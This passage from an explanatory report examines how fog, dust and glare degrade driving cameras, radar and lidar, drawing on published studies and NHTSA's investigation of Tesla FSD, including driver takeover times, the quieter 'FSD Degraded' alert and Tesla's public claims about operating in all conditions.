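Sunlight also scatters off the windshield, any dirt on it, and the surfaces inside the lens. The scattered light adds brightness across the image, including parts far from the sun. If the road measures 200 on the sensor's scale and a dark car on it measures 100, the car is 50% darker than the road. If scattered light adds 800 to both, they measure 1,000 and 900, and the car is only 10% darker. Most of the contrast is lost even though no pixel has reached its limit. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) describes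 the same loss of contrast across whole images, along with shifts in color.

A shorter exposure can keep some pixels from saturating, but it does not remove veiling glare. Halving the exposure gives readings of 500 and 450, so the car is still 10% darker. *Evaluation of High Dynamic Range Imaging Methods for Luminance Measurements* explains that light takes the same path through the lens however long the exposure lasts. Photon counting has the same limitation, since raw data can preserve the remaining 10% difference but cannot restore the original 50%.

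Little evidence exists on how often glare makes driving software miss objects. *FlareX* (2025) shows images in which lens flare hid bicycles and motorcycles from a detector, or made it mistake bicycles for motorcycles. The detector identified them correctly after the researchers removed the flare. These are selected examples and don't provide an error rate. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency lights affect driver assistance, points out that earlier work mostly measured image quality instead of detection, and used single pictures and ordinary cameras instead of video from driving cameras. In 2026, *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* still described the effect of flare on detection as largely overlooked.

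### How contrast fades in fog and dust

Because fog replaces light from the car ahead with stray light, the car's contrast with its background falls exponentially with distance:

C = C0·exp(−βd)

Here C0 is the contrast in clear air, d is the distance in meters, and β is the extinction coefficient, which measures how dense the fog is. Visibility, V, is traditionally the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. Since exp(−3.912) is 0.02,

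V = 3.912/β.

In fog with a visibility of 100 meters, β is about 0.039 per meter. A car 25 meters away keeps 38% of its contrast, a car at 50 meters keeps 14%, and a car at 100 meters keeps 2%.

Many engineers define visibility by a 5% threshold instead, which changes the constant from 3.912 to about 3.0. By that definition, 100-meter fog has a β of 0.030 and leaves 22% of the contrast at 50 meters. Two tests in "100-meter fog" can therefore differ in density by about 30% if they use different thresholds. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) mistakenly pairs 3.912 with the 5% threshold rather than the 2% one.

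The distance at which software loses an object also depends on how much the object contrasts with its background. Suppose the software needs a contrast of at least 5% and β is 0.039. A car with 50% contrast in clear air stays above that threshold out to 59 meters, while a gray car on a gray road, with only 10% contrast, drops below it at 18 meters. A Tesla traveling at 70 mph covers those distances in 1.9 and 0.6 seconds, respectively.

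Dust follows the same law, but contrast falls only inside the cloud. If a cloud is 20 meters thick and β inside it is 0.2 per meter, only about 2% of the contrast gets through, whether the car behind it is 25 or 80 meters away. The view can go from clear to useless as soon as the cloud drifts across the road.

Tests in dust are rare. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes one in which a pickup truck crossed in front of the cameras on an off-road track to raise dust. The researchers then replaced clear test images with dusty ones, a few at a time. The software divided scenes into their parts less accurately as the share of dusty images grew.

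### How much training can recover

In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) used a driving simulator to record the same traffic in clear air and in three densities of fog, which is impossible on a real road. They simulated 666 scenes of 20 seconds each and tested YOLOv8, a widely used open-source detector, on the simulated camera images. The virtual car was a Tesla Model 3, but the cameras and software were not Tesla's.

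The table's scores are mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles and raises fewer false alarms, up to a perfect score of 1. Visibility follows the 5% definition.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 meters | Detector trained on clear images | Detector trained on that fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 0.692 | – |
| 165 meters | 41% | 0.561 | 0.693 |
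| 100 meters | 22% | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 meters | 5% | 0.272 | 0.647 |

In the densest fog, the detector trained on clear images found 25% of the vehicles, and the one trained on fog found 59%. Both were tested on the same images, so the first detector failed to use information that the camera had captured. This is one of the better results for a camera-only design because it suggests that a company with enough examples of fog can recover much of the loss through training. It also adds importance to NHTSA's question about how many such images Tesla used.

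In the densest fog, vehicles between 50 and 100 meters away had faded too far for any detector to resolve, even one trained on fog. The simulation is also easier than a real road, where water collects on the glass. In 100-meter fog, the fog-trained detector scored higher than the other detector did in clear air. Panwar and colleagues explain that the fog hid distracting background, while every vehicle counted in the scoring was within 100 meters. On a highway, a car has to detect vehicles farther away than that.

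They also tried software that removes the fog from an image before it reaches the detector. The best version recovered only a third to a half of the lost score. The program that produced by far the most faithful pictures helped the detector no more than a simple method from 2009. A clear-looking video from a car in fog or glare is therefore weak evidence that the car's software can detect the objects in the video.

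### Why radar gets through

Waves pass almost undisturbed through particles much smaller than their wavelength. Automotive radar works at 77 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimeters. Fog droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimeter, according to Panwar and colleagues, so even the largest are about 100 times smaller than the wavelength. Most airborne dust is also far smaller than the wavelength. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a survey of the field, calls the effect of fog and smoke on these waves negligible. Rain disturbs radar more because raindrops can be nearly as large as the wavelength, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026).

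In a small experiment described in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), researchers threw balls toward a radar of the kind that small drones can carry. The radar detected 87% of the balls in the light, 91% in the dark and 80% in smoke, while a camera failed to capture the ball in darkness or smoke. The balls were only a few meters away, so the test is little evidence of how the sensors perform at highway distances.

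Radar's main weakness is its low resolution. The imaging radar used for K-Radar, a public dataset of recorded drives, divides its view into cells about 1 degree wide and 0.8 degrees tall. At 100 meters, each cell covers roughly 1.7 by 1.4 meters, about the size of the back of a car. A research lidar with a resolution of 0.1 by 0.05 degrees would take about 160 measurements in the same area. Even a modern radar may therefore receive too few echoes from a distant car to show its shape. Stopped cars are the hardest for radar, as they were for the one Tesla dropped.

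Hamilton and Heckman (2026), in *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar*, used the K-Radar dataset to compare how well software could list the objects in a scene from camera and radar data. They scored each system from 0 to 1 on how well its list matched the scene. In fog, the camera system scored 0.04, and more than 90% of the objects it listed were types of object that were not in the scene. The two radar systems they compared in each kind of weather always scored above 0.44.

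The gap is limited evidence that radar outperforms cameras in fog, because all the fog data came from one drive on a mountain road and none of the systems had trained on fog. The radar systems also had a training stage that the camera system did not. Given what Panwar and colleagues found about training, a camera system trained on foggy images might have done much better. The experiment does show that radar still provided usable information about the road when a camera system not trained on fog provided almost none.

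### Lidar in fog and dust

Lidar emits its own light, so it does not depend on daylight, but fog scatters laser light strongly because the light's wavelength is about a thousandth of a millimeter. The light also crosses the fog both on the way out and on the way back, so the strength of the echo falls as exp(−2βd). In fog with a β of 0.039, the echo from a car 50 meters away has 2% of the strength it would have in clear air.

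A lidar measures when each echo arrives, so it can separate a distant car from nearby fog even when the car's echo is weak. But it may discard the car's echo. For *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) parked cars 10 to 20 meters from a lidar in an outdoor lot and used a fog machine to put patches of fog between the cars and the lidar. They recorded 7,527 frames of the full returning signal, which commercial lidars normally process internally and do not release.

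Most lidars report only the two or three strongest echoes for each beam. In the hardest recordings, where fog had cut the cars' echoes to less than 40% of their normal strength, the car's echo was among the top three in only 34.9% of the beams aimed at a car, compared with 65.8% in moderate fog. In those hardest recordings, an ordinary lidar would have lost the car in about two-thirds of the beams at a distance of no more than 20 meters. Some of the lost echoes were still in the raw signal, so better processing could recover them.

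The choice of which echo a lidar keeps from each beam also matters in dust. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes a test in which a vehicle raised a dense cloud in front of cones and a mannequin. When the lidar kept the strongest echo, the cloud dominated the picture. Keeping the last echo to arrive preserved more of the ground and other surfaces behind the dust.

In dense fog, lidar can have a shorter range than the human eye. According to *MVDFusion*, a 2026 paper on detecting vehicles in fog, a β of 0.08 cuts the range of one common lidar to 15 meters. The visibility formula gives a visibility of 49 meters in the same fog, or 37 meters under the 5% definition. In Lee's six runs with a real car in heavy fog on a closed track, the lidar first detected an object at 27 to 47 meters. A car at 40 mph covers those distances in 1.5 to 2.6 seconds.

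Lee's main idea, which bears directly on the alleged defect, was to measure fog from its lidar echoes. Most lidar software deletes these echoes as noise, but the faster they weaken over the first 3 meters, the denser the fog. The car could update its estimate of the fog's density about 14 times a second. When Lee added a statistical model fitted to the other runs, the method predicted the distance of first detection to within 2 meters on average.

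A car with lidar could therefore measure fog directly, whereas FSD has to estimate it from camera images alone. Fog barely affects radar, so radar could not measure it this way and could only help by detecting a vehicle that the cameras had missed.

### Two years of British weather

Test chambers make fog on demand, but the fog is only a few meters deep, its droplets often differ from natural ones, and the walls can reflect radar. For *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (2026), Smith, Dudley and colleagues from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office tested sensors outdoors instead. From January 2022 to March 2024, they pointed the sensors at fixed targets up to 250 meters away. Mist or fog reduced visibility to below 1,000 meters for 206 hours of that period.

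On a foggy morning in August 2022, visibility fell to 49 meters. As the fog cleared, the lidar's echoes grew stronger until visibility reached about 750 meters, then leveled off. The camera's images also became slightly sharper, until changing daylight made the measurements unstable.

On another foggy morning, the radar signal kept weakening for hours while visibility stayed about the same. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water building up on the targets and the sensor. The small size of fog droplets explains why radar passes through foggy air, but not how it performs when the sensor is wet. In rain of more than 100 millimeters an hour, mixed with some hail, the echo from one target dropped by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its strength.

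Water on the glass affected the camera even more. Drops on its window during light rain sometimes blurred the image more than much heavier rain had earlier that day, which could not have been predicted from a weather report. Smith and colleagues conclude that no simple limit on rain or visibility can determine when a sensor is reliable, so the vehicle must partly assess this itself.

Their results therefore support the purpose of Tesla's degradation detection system, and suggest that cars with radar and lidar need one too. The paper notes that direct sun close to a target can affect both cameras and lidar, but its results do not cover glare because the days it analyzes were overcast, rainy or foggy.

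### Combining the sensors

Estimates of what radar adds vary widely. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) simulated vehicles that share what their sensors detect. In fog, lidar with cameras scored 33 out of 100 for average precision, while radar with cameras scored 65. Panwar and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from adding radar to a system that already had cameras and lidar. The system's score rose from 0.655 to 0.663 in their densest fog, and by about as little in lighter fog.

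The results differ partly because radar replaced a lidar badly degraded by fog in the first study but supplemented a working lidar in the second. The second study's radar also covered only a forward wedge containing 43% of the vehicles. Panwar and colleagues did not apply any fog effects to the radar data, which if anything favored radar. They also did not compare cameras alone with cameras plus radar, the comparison closest to Tesla's choice.

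Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, studied how a combination of sensors performs when one of them is blinded. They sorted the K-Radar recordings by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the camera image. They then added a camera to existing detectors that used lidar and radar. The table gives the average precision of one of these detectors, out of 100.

| Camera image | Lidar and radar | With a camera added | With a camera and a reliability check |
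|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Partly obscured | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| Fully obscured | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

The camera helped the system when the image was clear but made it worse when the image was fully obscured. A second detector's performance dropped much more, from 38.8 to 25.4. This supports Musk's general point that an extra sensor can do harm, although here the camera caused the harm. The reliability check, which estimates how far to trust each part of the image, removed nearly all of that harm.

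The check learned to recognize unreliable images by comparing camera data with lidar and radar data during training, but once trained it needs only the camera image. A camera-only car could in principle use such a check, so the lack of radar in customers' cars does not rule out a good degradation detector.

Scores from different kinds of weather are hard to compare because the drives can differ in other ways. The same lidar-radar detector scored 89.7 in fog and 76.8 in normal weather, probably because the foggy drives had easier traffic. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations train and test software on the same types of weather. Good scores on those tests are weak evidence of how the software would perform in other weather. An average score can also hide poor performance at some distances. In *ATN3D* (2026), two detectors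 that combine lidar and radar scored 26% and 28% lower at long range than at short range in heavy fog.

### Mark Rober's painted wall

The best-known public test is a March 2025 video in which Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, compared a Tesla Model Y with a Lexus RX fitted with Luminar lidar. In one test, the Tesla drove at 40 mph toward a dummy dressed as a child, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Goes Up Against A Road Runner-Style Painted Wall*.

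The Car Guide's *Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* reported that the Tesla avoided the dummy when the dummy was still, moving, or in front of blinding lights, but not in fog or heavy rain. The Tesla also drove through a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Lexus passed all six tests.

The Tesla was running Autopilot, not FSD. Brad Templeton's blog, Brad Ideas, included the criticism that nobody should expect a driver aid like Autopilot to handle such scenes, and that the video should have tested the current state of the art. ZME Science answered this kind of objection by saying that FSD relies on cameras too. That is a reason to test FSD in the same fog, but it doesn't show how FSD would perform, because different software can get very different results from the same images.

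Rober also staged the tests to entertain. Critics said the video's editing favored lidar, and some suspected undisclosed advertising, according to TweakTown's *Tesla Autopilot crash test against wall painted to look like a road*. The lidar's success in fog is hard to compare with the results of Ikeda and colleagues without a measurement of the fog's density. They found that a car's echo can disappear among stronger echoes when fog is thick enough.

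The painted wall test attracted the most attention but is the least relevant to NHTSA's investigation. The air was clear and the cameras had a good view of a misleading object, so a degradation detector would not have been triggered. The test with bright lights, which the Tesla passed, comes closer to glare, but lamps behind a dummy are a poor substitute for low sun on a dirty windshield.

A Tesla owner, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the wall test with FSD. A car with version 12 did not stop, but a Cybertruck with version 13 did, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the 'painted wall test' while FSD v12 fails* (2025). Carscoops attributed the different results to the newer software, but the vehicle and its hardware could also have made a difference, since Paul used two vehicles. The retest shows how quickly a result for one version can go out of date. Paul did not repeat the fog test,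 which would have been more useful to NHTSA.

### The distances NHTSA has asked for

Tesla could supply much of the data the published tests lack. In request 8 of its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify an object in clear, well-lit conditions, in fog, in smoke, and in glare or direct sunlight. It also asked how accurately FSD measures relative speed in each condition and what wavelengths its sensors use. None of these figures were public by early December.

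The distance at which the software detects an object can be much longer than the distance at which it classifies the object. At 120 meters, it might detect something in the lane but be unable to distinguish a truck from the shadow of a bridge. If it brakes only for objects it can classify, the shorter distance limits how early it can brake.

NHTSA asked Tesla to state how severe each condition was, such as by giving the visibility or the fog's density. Those measurements would let NHTSA's engineers apply the contrast formula and compare Tesla's figures with published tests. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must provide comparable test data or, failing that, explain how and why it expects performance to differ from that in clear conditions. If Tesla could offer only an explanation, that would mean it had put FSD on the road without measuring how far it can see in fog or glare.

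The request does not list dust, although NHTSA names airborne dust among the conditions under investigation and asks about it elsewhere in the letter. Smoke may be a rough substitute, but smoke particles are usually finer than road dust particles, and a dust cloud can arrive much more suddenly.

NHTSA could use these distances to work out when FSD should treat its view as degraded. Suppose a car at 70 mph starts braking half a second after it classifies a stopped truck, and slows by 7 meters per second every second. It needs about 86 meters to stop. If fog has cut its classification distance to 60 meters, it will hit the truck at about 42 mph. It could stop in time only if it were traveling at 57 mph or less. The same view can therefore be adequate at 50 mph but inadequate at 70.

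## Warnings, driver attention and what drivers were told

Drivers take longer than the software to start braking, so a warning has to come before the point when the car would need to brake by itself. How much earlier depends on how quickly drivers take over, how closely they were watching the road, and whether they notice the alert. In 2024, Tesla made one of FSD's visibility alerts less conspicuous. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla's public statements overstated what FSD can do.

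### The distance a warning needs

The distance a car covers between an alert and a full stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t is the time the driver takes to start braking, and a is the braking rate. At 65 mph, or 29 meters per second, a 2-second takeover uses up 58 meters. Braking at 7 meters per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another 60. The total is about 118 meters. If fog hides a stopped truck until it is 100 meters away, and the driver gets the alert at that moment, the car will hit the truck at about 36 mph.

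By the same calculation, the car could stop within 100 meters only if it were traveling below about 58 mph. On a wet road, where it might slow by only 5 meters per second each second, stopping from 65 mph would take about 143 meters.

An alert about fog can come long before the truck appears, but it helps only if the driver then slows down. A driver who watches more closely but stays at 65 mph has to start braking within 1.4 seconds of the truck coming into view, even on a dry road.

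The car could make up the difference by slowing as it gives the alert. If it slows by 3 meters per second every second during the 2-second takeover, it will be down to 52 mph when the driver brakes hard, and it will stop about 90 meters from where the alert began. The alert alone would not prevent this collision, but adding 2 seconds of moderate braking would. The alleged defect, as NHTSA now defines it, concerns only detection and warning, but whether a warning is timely depends on what the car does before the driver brakes.

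### How quickly drivers take over

Two seconds is a reasonable figure, but takeover times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a research review, cites an analysis of 520 published cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average. Drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are doing another task, especially a mentally demanding one. Many of the longest times probably come from experiments in which drivers were free to do something else, which a Level 2 driver is not.

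*Assessing data imbalance correction methods and gaze entropy for collision prediction* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) examined a system closer to FSD. In a University of Leeds driving simulator, 38 people used a hands-off Level 2 system at 70 mph. After about two minutes of automated driving, the system sounded a tone and changed a steering-wheel icon from steady green to flashing red. In the critical trials, the car ahead began braking at the same moment, leaving 3 or 5 seconds before a collision.

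Drivers crashed in 29 of 294 critical trials, all of which gave them 3 seconds to respond. Since the design split the trials about equally, about one in five of the 3-second trials ended in a crash. Drivers who crashed braked after 1.71 seconds on average, compared with 1.24 seconds for those who avoided a collision. A demanding memory task made little difference, with 13 crashes among drivers doing the task and 16 among those only watching the road. Drivers whose gaze had wandered more erratically before the alert were more likely to crash.

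Some of the test conditions made it easier for drivers to respond quickly. They had instructions to watch for hazards, they got a request every few minutes, and the alert combined sound with a flashing red light. An owner who has used FSD for months without seeing a visibility alert would probably take longer to respond.

Some production cars give far less than 3 seconds' warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars that drifted out of their lanes when they reached the limits of their steering systems. The cars alerted the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. A driver who waited for either alert would have had almost no chance of preventing the departure, though a lane departure is a different failure from a lost camera view.

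On real roads, drivers often step in without waiting for an alert. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They reviewed 6,206 in which the driver was following the lane or another car, not turning or stopping at a light. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases.

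The danger often continued after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, that time was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This supports NHTSA's decision to count crashes in which FSD switched off shortly before impact.

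The clips omit drivers who never took over, so they cannot be used to measure how often drivers miss a failure. Wang and Zhou found that in these clips, braking after a takeover closely followed "looming," the rate at which the gap to the car ahead closes relative to the distance left. A driver sees looming as the car ahead growing larger. Glare or fog can hide that cue until the car is close, which may be why supervising is harder in those conditions.

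The table applies the stopping formula to the times in these studies, with braking at 7 meters per second every second.

| Time before braking | Source of the figure | Distance to stop from 65 mph | Highest speed for stopping within 100 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 seconds | Manufacturers' cases | 93 meters | 68 mph |
| 1.71 seconds | Leeds drivers who crashed | 110 meters | 61 mph |
| 2 seconds | Assumption used above | 118 meters | 58 mph |
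| 2.72 seconds | Average in published studies | 139 meters | 51 mph |

### How attention fades

Drivers using automation can look at a hazard and still react late. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph, both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system. They told the drivers that the system could not detect hazards. Eye tracking showed that drivers looked at the hazards about equally early either way. But with the system on, they braked or steered 0.64 to 1.05 seconds later, depending on the hazard, and a car at 65 mph travels 29 meters in one second.

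With the system on, the drivers were also less likely to react to a pedestrian who walked toward the road and then stopped at the edge. They tended to wait to see what the person did, whereas when driving themselves they tended to slow down in case the person stepped out. Slowing down for fog or glare before any obstacle appears requires the same kind of caution.

NHTSA suspects that FSD has what researchers call silent failures, in which the system does not detect its own problem and so gives no alert. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted to silent failures faster with their hands on the wheel than off it. Fortune (2025) reported that FSD does not require hands on the wheel. Lee and colleagues also cite a 40-minute test by Greenlee and colleagues. Drivers using Level 2 automation spotted hazards about as well overall as manual drivers,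 but their ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined more during the drive.

Drivers' habits also change over weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, gave 14 people Teslas with Autopilot. They drove about 12,000 miles with the system on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 3 miles, according to Malay Mail (2024). They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that drivers who learn that a nudge counts as paying attention will nudge the wheel.

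In a separate four-week trial, 29 drivers used Volvo's Pilot Assist. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that two of the three groups were more likely to be distracted or take both hands off the wheel in the second half of the trial. The third group did so often from the start. Both studies were small, and neither tested FSD, which now checks drivers' attention mainly with a camera.

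Better software can make the problem worse because drivers get less practice at catching its mistakes. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on November 21, 2026, and said a new vision component had improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Tesla did not publish the underlying rate, but *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly 50,000 miles between such interventions. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to make one about once every four years. Overall risk could still fall sharply, but drivers don't stay equally alert for four years, so they would depend more on the warning when the cameras lost their view.

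### Tesla's driver monitoring

Tesla uses a camera above the rearview mirror to check whether the driver is paying attention, a feature it introduced in 2021 for some cars with Autopilot. The software estimates the probability of various driver behaviors, and the car can respond when one passes a threshold, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*. If an FSD driver looks at a phone for too long, the car gives a warning and can eventually disengage FSD and issue a "strike." Five strikes lead to a suspension of FSD, Electrek reported.

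FSD's attention reminders compared well with those of other systems in 2024. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* placed them just behind those of a system that began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds of inattention. Seven other systems did not combine two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 15 seconds.

Tesla has since relaxed the checks. In 2025, it made version 13.2.9 less sensitive to brief glances away from the road, a change that Elluswamy, its head of Autopilot software, called "much needed," according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. According to Shop4Tesla, an accessories retailer, Tesla relaxed them further in version 14, arguing that the software had improved and that some drivers switched FSD off to check their phones without getting a strike. The second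 argument has some force, since a driver who looks at a phone with FSD off isn't watching the road and doesn't have the software's help. But Tesla could have discouraged this by keeping the checks on for a while after a driver switches FSD off.

By June 2026, how strictly the system monitored drivers' attention depended on the driving style they had chosen. The faster "Mad Max" setting gave warnings quickly, while "Standard" allowed extended phone use, according to Tesletter's *Issue 412*. Teslarati, an enthusiast site, posted a test of version 14.3.3 in which the driver used a phone for 80 seconds without an alert. These are individual drives, but at 65 mph a car travels more than 1.4 miles in 80 seconds, far enough to enter fog or turn into low sun.

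Tesla's release notes for the same version described a more accurate driver monitor with better eye tracking, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026). Tesletter adds that it works better with eyewear and in difficult lighting. These improvements matter in glare, when low sun can shine into the cabin camera and drivers put on sunglasses. Even a perfect eye tracker would not have detected the Leeds drivers' slow reactions, because they were looking at the hazard.

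It is not public whether FSD monitors the driver more strictly when its view gets worse. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain how it keeps drivers ready to intervene in reduced visibility and how that strategy has changed. It also asked which hand positions and activities Tesla considers acceptable, and how they affect a driver's ability to intervene. The answers about hand positions and activities were due on August 12, but Tesla got an extension to September 23 for the question about its strategy. None of the answers were public by early December.

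### The quieter alert

In 2024, Tesla changed the color of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not known. NHTSA has asked the company to explain the decision and to provide any tests of how the changes affected drivers' ability to recognize that they needed to intervene.

Experiments suggest that a silent visual alert is worse at getting people to take over than one combined with sound or vibration. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts, summarizes two comparisons of visual, audible and vibrating takeover requests. Politis and colleagues (2015) found that people took over faster after urgent requests that combined several kinds of signal, and less well after a visual signal alone. Yun and Yang (2020) found that all three signals together worked best and a visual signal alone worked worst.

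Drivers have to be looking at or near a message to notice it, but they can hear a chime while looking anywhere. The chime's advantage could be larger in glare, which can make a screen hard to read. The message's color matters too, because cars conventionally use red for a problem that needs immediate action and yellow for one that needs caution. A driver who sees a yellow message may reasonably take it as information about FSD rather than a request to brake.

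Still, Tesla may have had a good reason to keep the alert quiet. If it often came on while FSD was driving well, drivers could have learned to ignore a red message and a chime. An early, quiet alert followed by a loud one if the view gets worse can be better than a single loud alert that Tesla has to delay to avoid false alarms. Whether FSD works this way depends on its other alerts. NHTSA asked for a list of them, including their colors, sounds, triggers and duration, and whether the driver can swipe them away.

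It is also unclear exactly when Tesla made the change. It came after the November 2023 crash at Rimrock, so it cannot have contributed to that one. The other three crashes that prompted the investigation happened in the first five months of 2024, and the change could have come before or after them. Tesla could also have made it alongside the update to the detection system that began that June. If the new detector triggered alerts more often, Tesla might have made them quieter to compensate. The change would matter only in crashes where FSD detected the poor view and triggered the alert.

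### Fifteen public statements

Drivers already have some idea of what FSD can handle before an alert appears. In request 12 of its July 2026 letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk. It asked Tesla whether each statement matches what FSD was designed to do and what it has done in testing or use, whether the statement implies more capability than FSD has, and whether Tesla plans to revise or clarify it.

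Nine of the 15 deal with driving conditions or the driver's attention. The dates in the table come from the posts' identification numbers, which encode the time of posting.

| Date | Who | Statement | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Musk | "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" | Reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight |
| August 2025 | Tesla | FSD works anywhere it is available, not only "in perfect conditions" | Post about traffic, construction and detours |
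| January 2026 | Tesla | "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" | Reply to a video that the driver filmed from inside the car in poor visibility |
| March 2026 | Tesla | FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions" | General promotion |
| May 2025 | Musk | "Make your espresso on the road while your Tesla drives itself" | Video of a driver leaning back, out of reach of the wheel, and talking of a nap |
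| July 2025 | Tesla | FSD "gives you back time & energy" | Video of drivers dancing and using coffee makers |
| August 2025 | Musk | An update "will substantially reduce the need for driver attention" | Comment on a coming version |
| November 2025 | Tesla | "a computer must make all driving decisions" | Image arguing that computers never get sleepy |
| December 2025 | Musk | "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" | Reply to a driver asking about texting while using FSD |

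Three of the other six statements present FSD as close to full autonomy. Tesla's website says that it "Drives for You," with a footnote that the driver must supervise. One post calls FSD "effectively point-to-point autonomous transport," and another says that a $99 monthly subscription turns the car into the owner's supervised robotaxi. In the remaining three, which are about safety in general, Tesla says that FSD makes driving safer, adapts to unexpected scenarios, and can handle rare events because the fleet has driven so many miles.

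The two strongest statements about visibility are defensible if read literally, since a car that keeps moving through a snowstorm "can drive" in it and a system that stays engaged in fog "can operate" there. Drivers could not learn from either statement how far FSD can see or how likely it is to miss a stopped car. But Musk was replying to somebody who had named fog and direct sunlight as problems, and an ordinary reader would take the reply to mean that those problems were not serious.

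Musk's reply and Tesla's "whiteout" post came after NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation. Tesla posted the March 2026 statement about "specific conditions" less than two weeks after the investigation became an engineering analysis. All three are therefore useful evidence of how Tesla and Musk described FSD while the company knew of the agency's concern.

The statements are much weaker evidence of what caused the crashes. The earliest of the 14 posts dates from October 2024, after all four crashes that prompted the case, so the posts can't have influenced those drivers. Tesla and Musk may have made similar claims earlier, and drivers in the later crashes may have seen some of the posts, but NHTSA has not said so. NHTSA also asked for Tesla's research on what consumers believe FSD can do in reduced visibility, to connect the statements to driver behavior more generally.

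### The manual and the product names

Tesla's written instructions are much more cautious. The owner's manual warns that low visibility, including fog and direct sun, can significantly degrade FSD's performance. After Musk's reply about texting, Fortune reported that the Model Y manual also tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. Tesla holds that the driver is responsible at all times, and its lawyers have argued that owners see clear and repeated disclaimers when they buy and use the system, according to iTiger's *Tesla Motors Challenges California DMV Over False Advertising Ruling on Autopilot Claims*.

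Request 12 makes this position somewhat harder to defend. If Tesla answers that FSD can operate in all conditions, it will be harder to argue that drivers should have known not to trust it in fog. If Tesla answers that the statement goes too far, it will concede that its chief executive gave drivers wrong information about the conditions at issue in this case. Tesla's answer was due on August 12, and it did not ask for an extension, according to NHTSA's memo on the deadlines.

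In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a claim that trips would need "no action required by the person in the driver's seat." After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. On December 16, the DMV agreed that the names were misleading but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot."

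Tesla avoided a suspension after it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, having already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla still sued to overturn the DMV's false advertising finding. Its complaint, dated February 13, 2026, said the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Tesla's lawyers argued that the DMV had never shown that any California consumers were misled.

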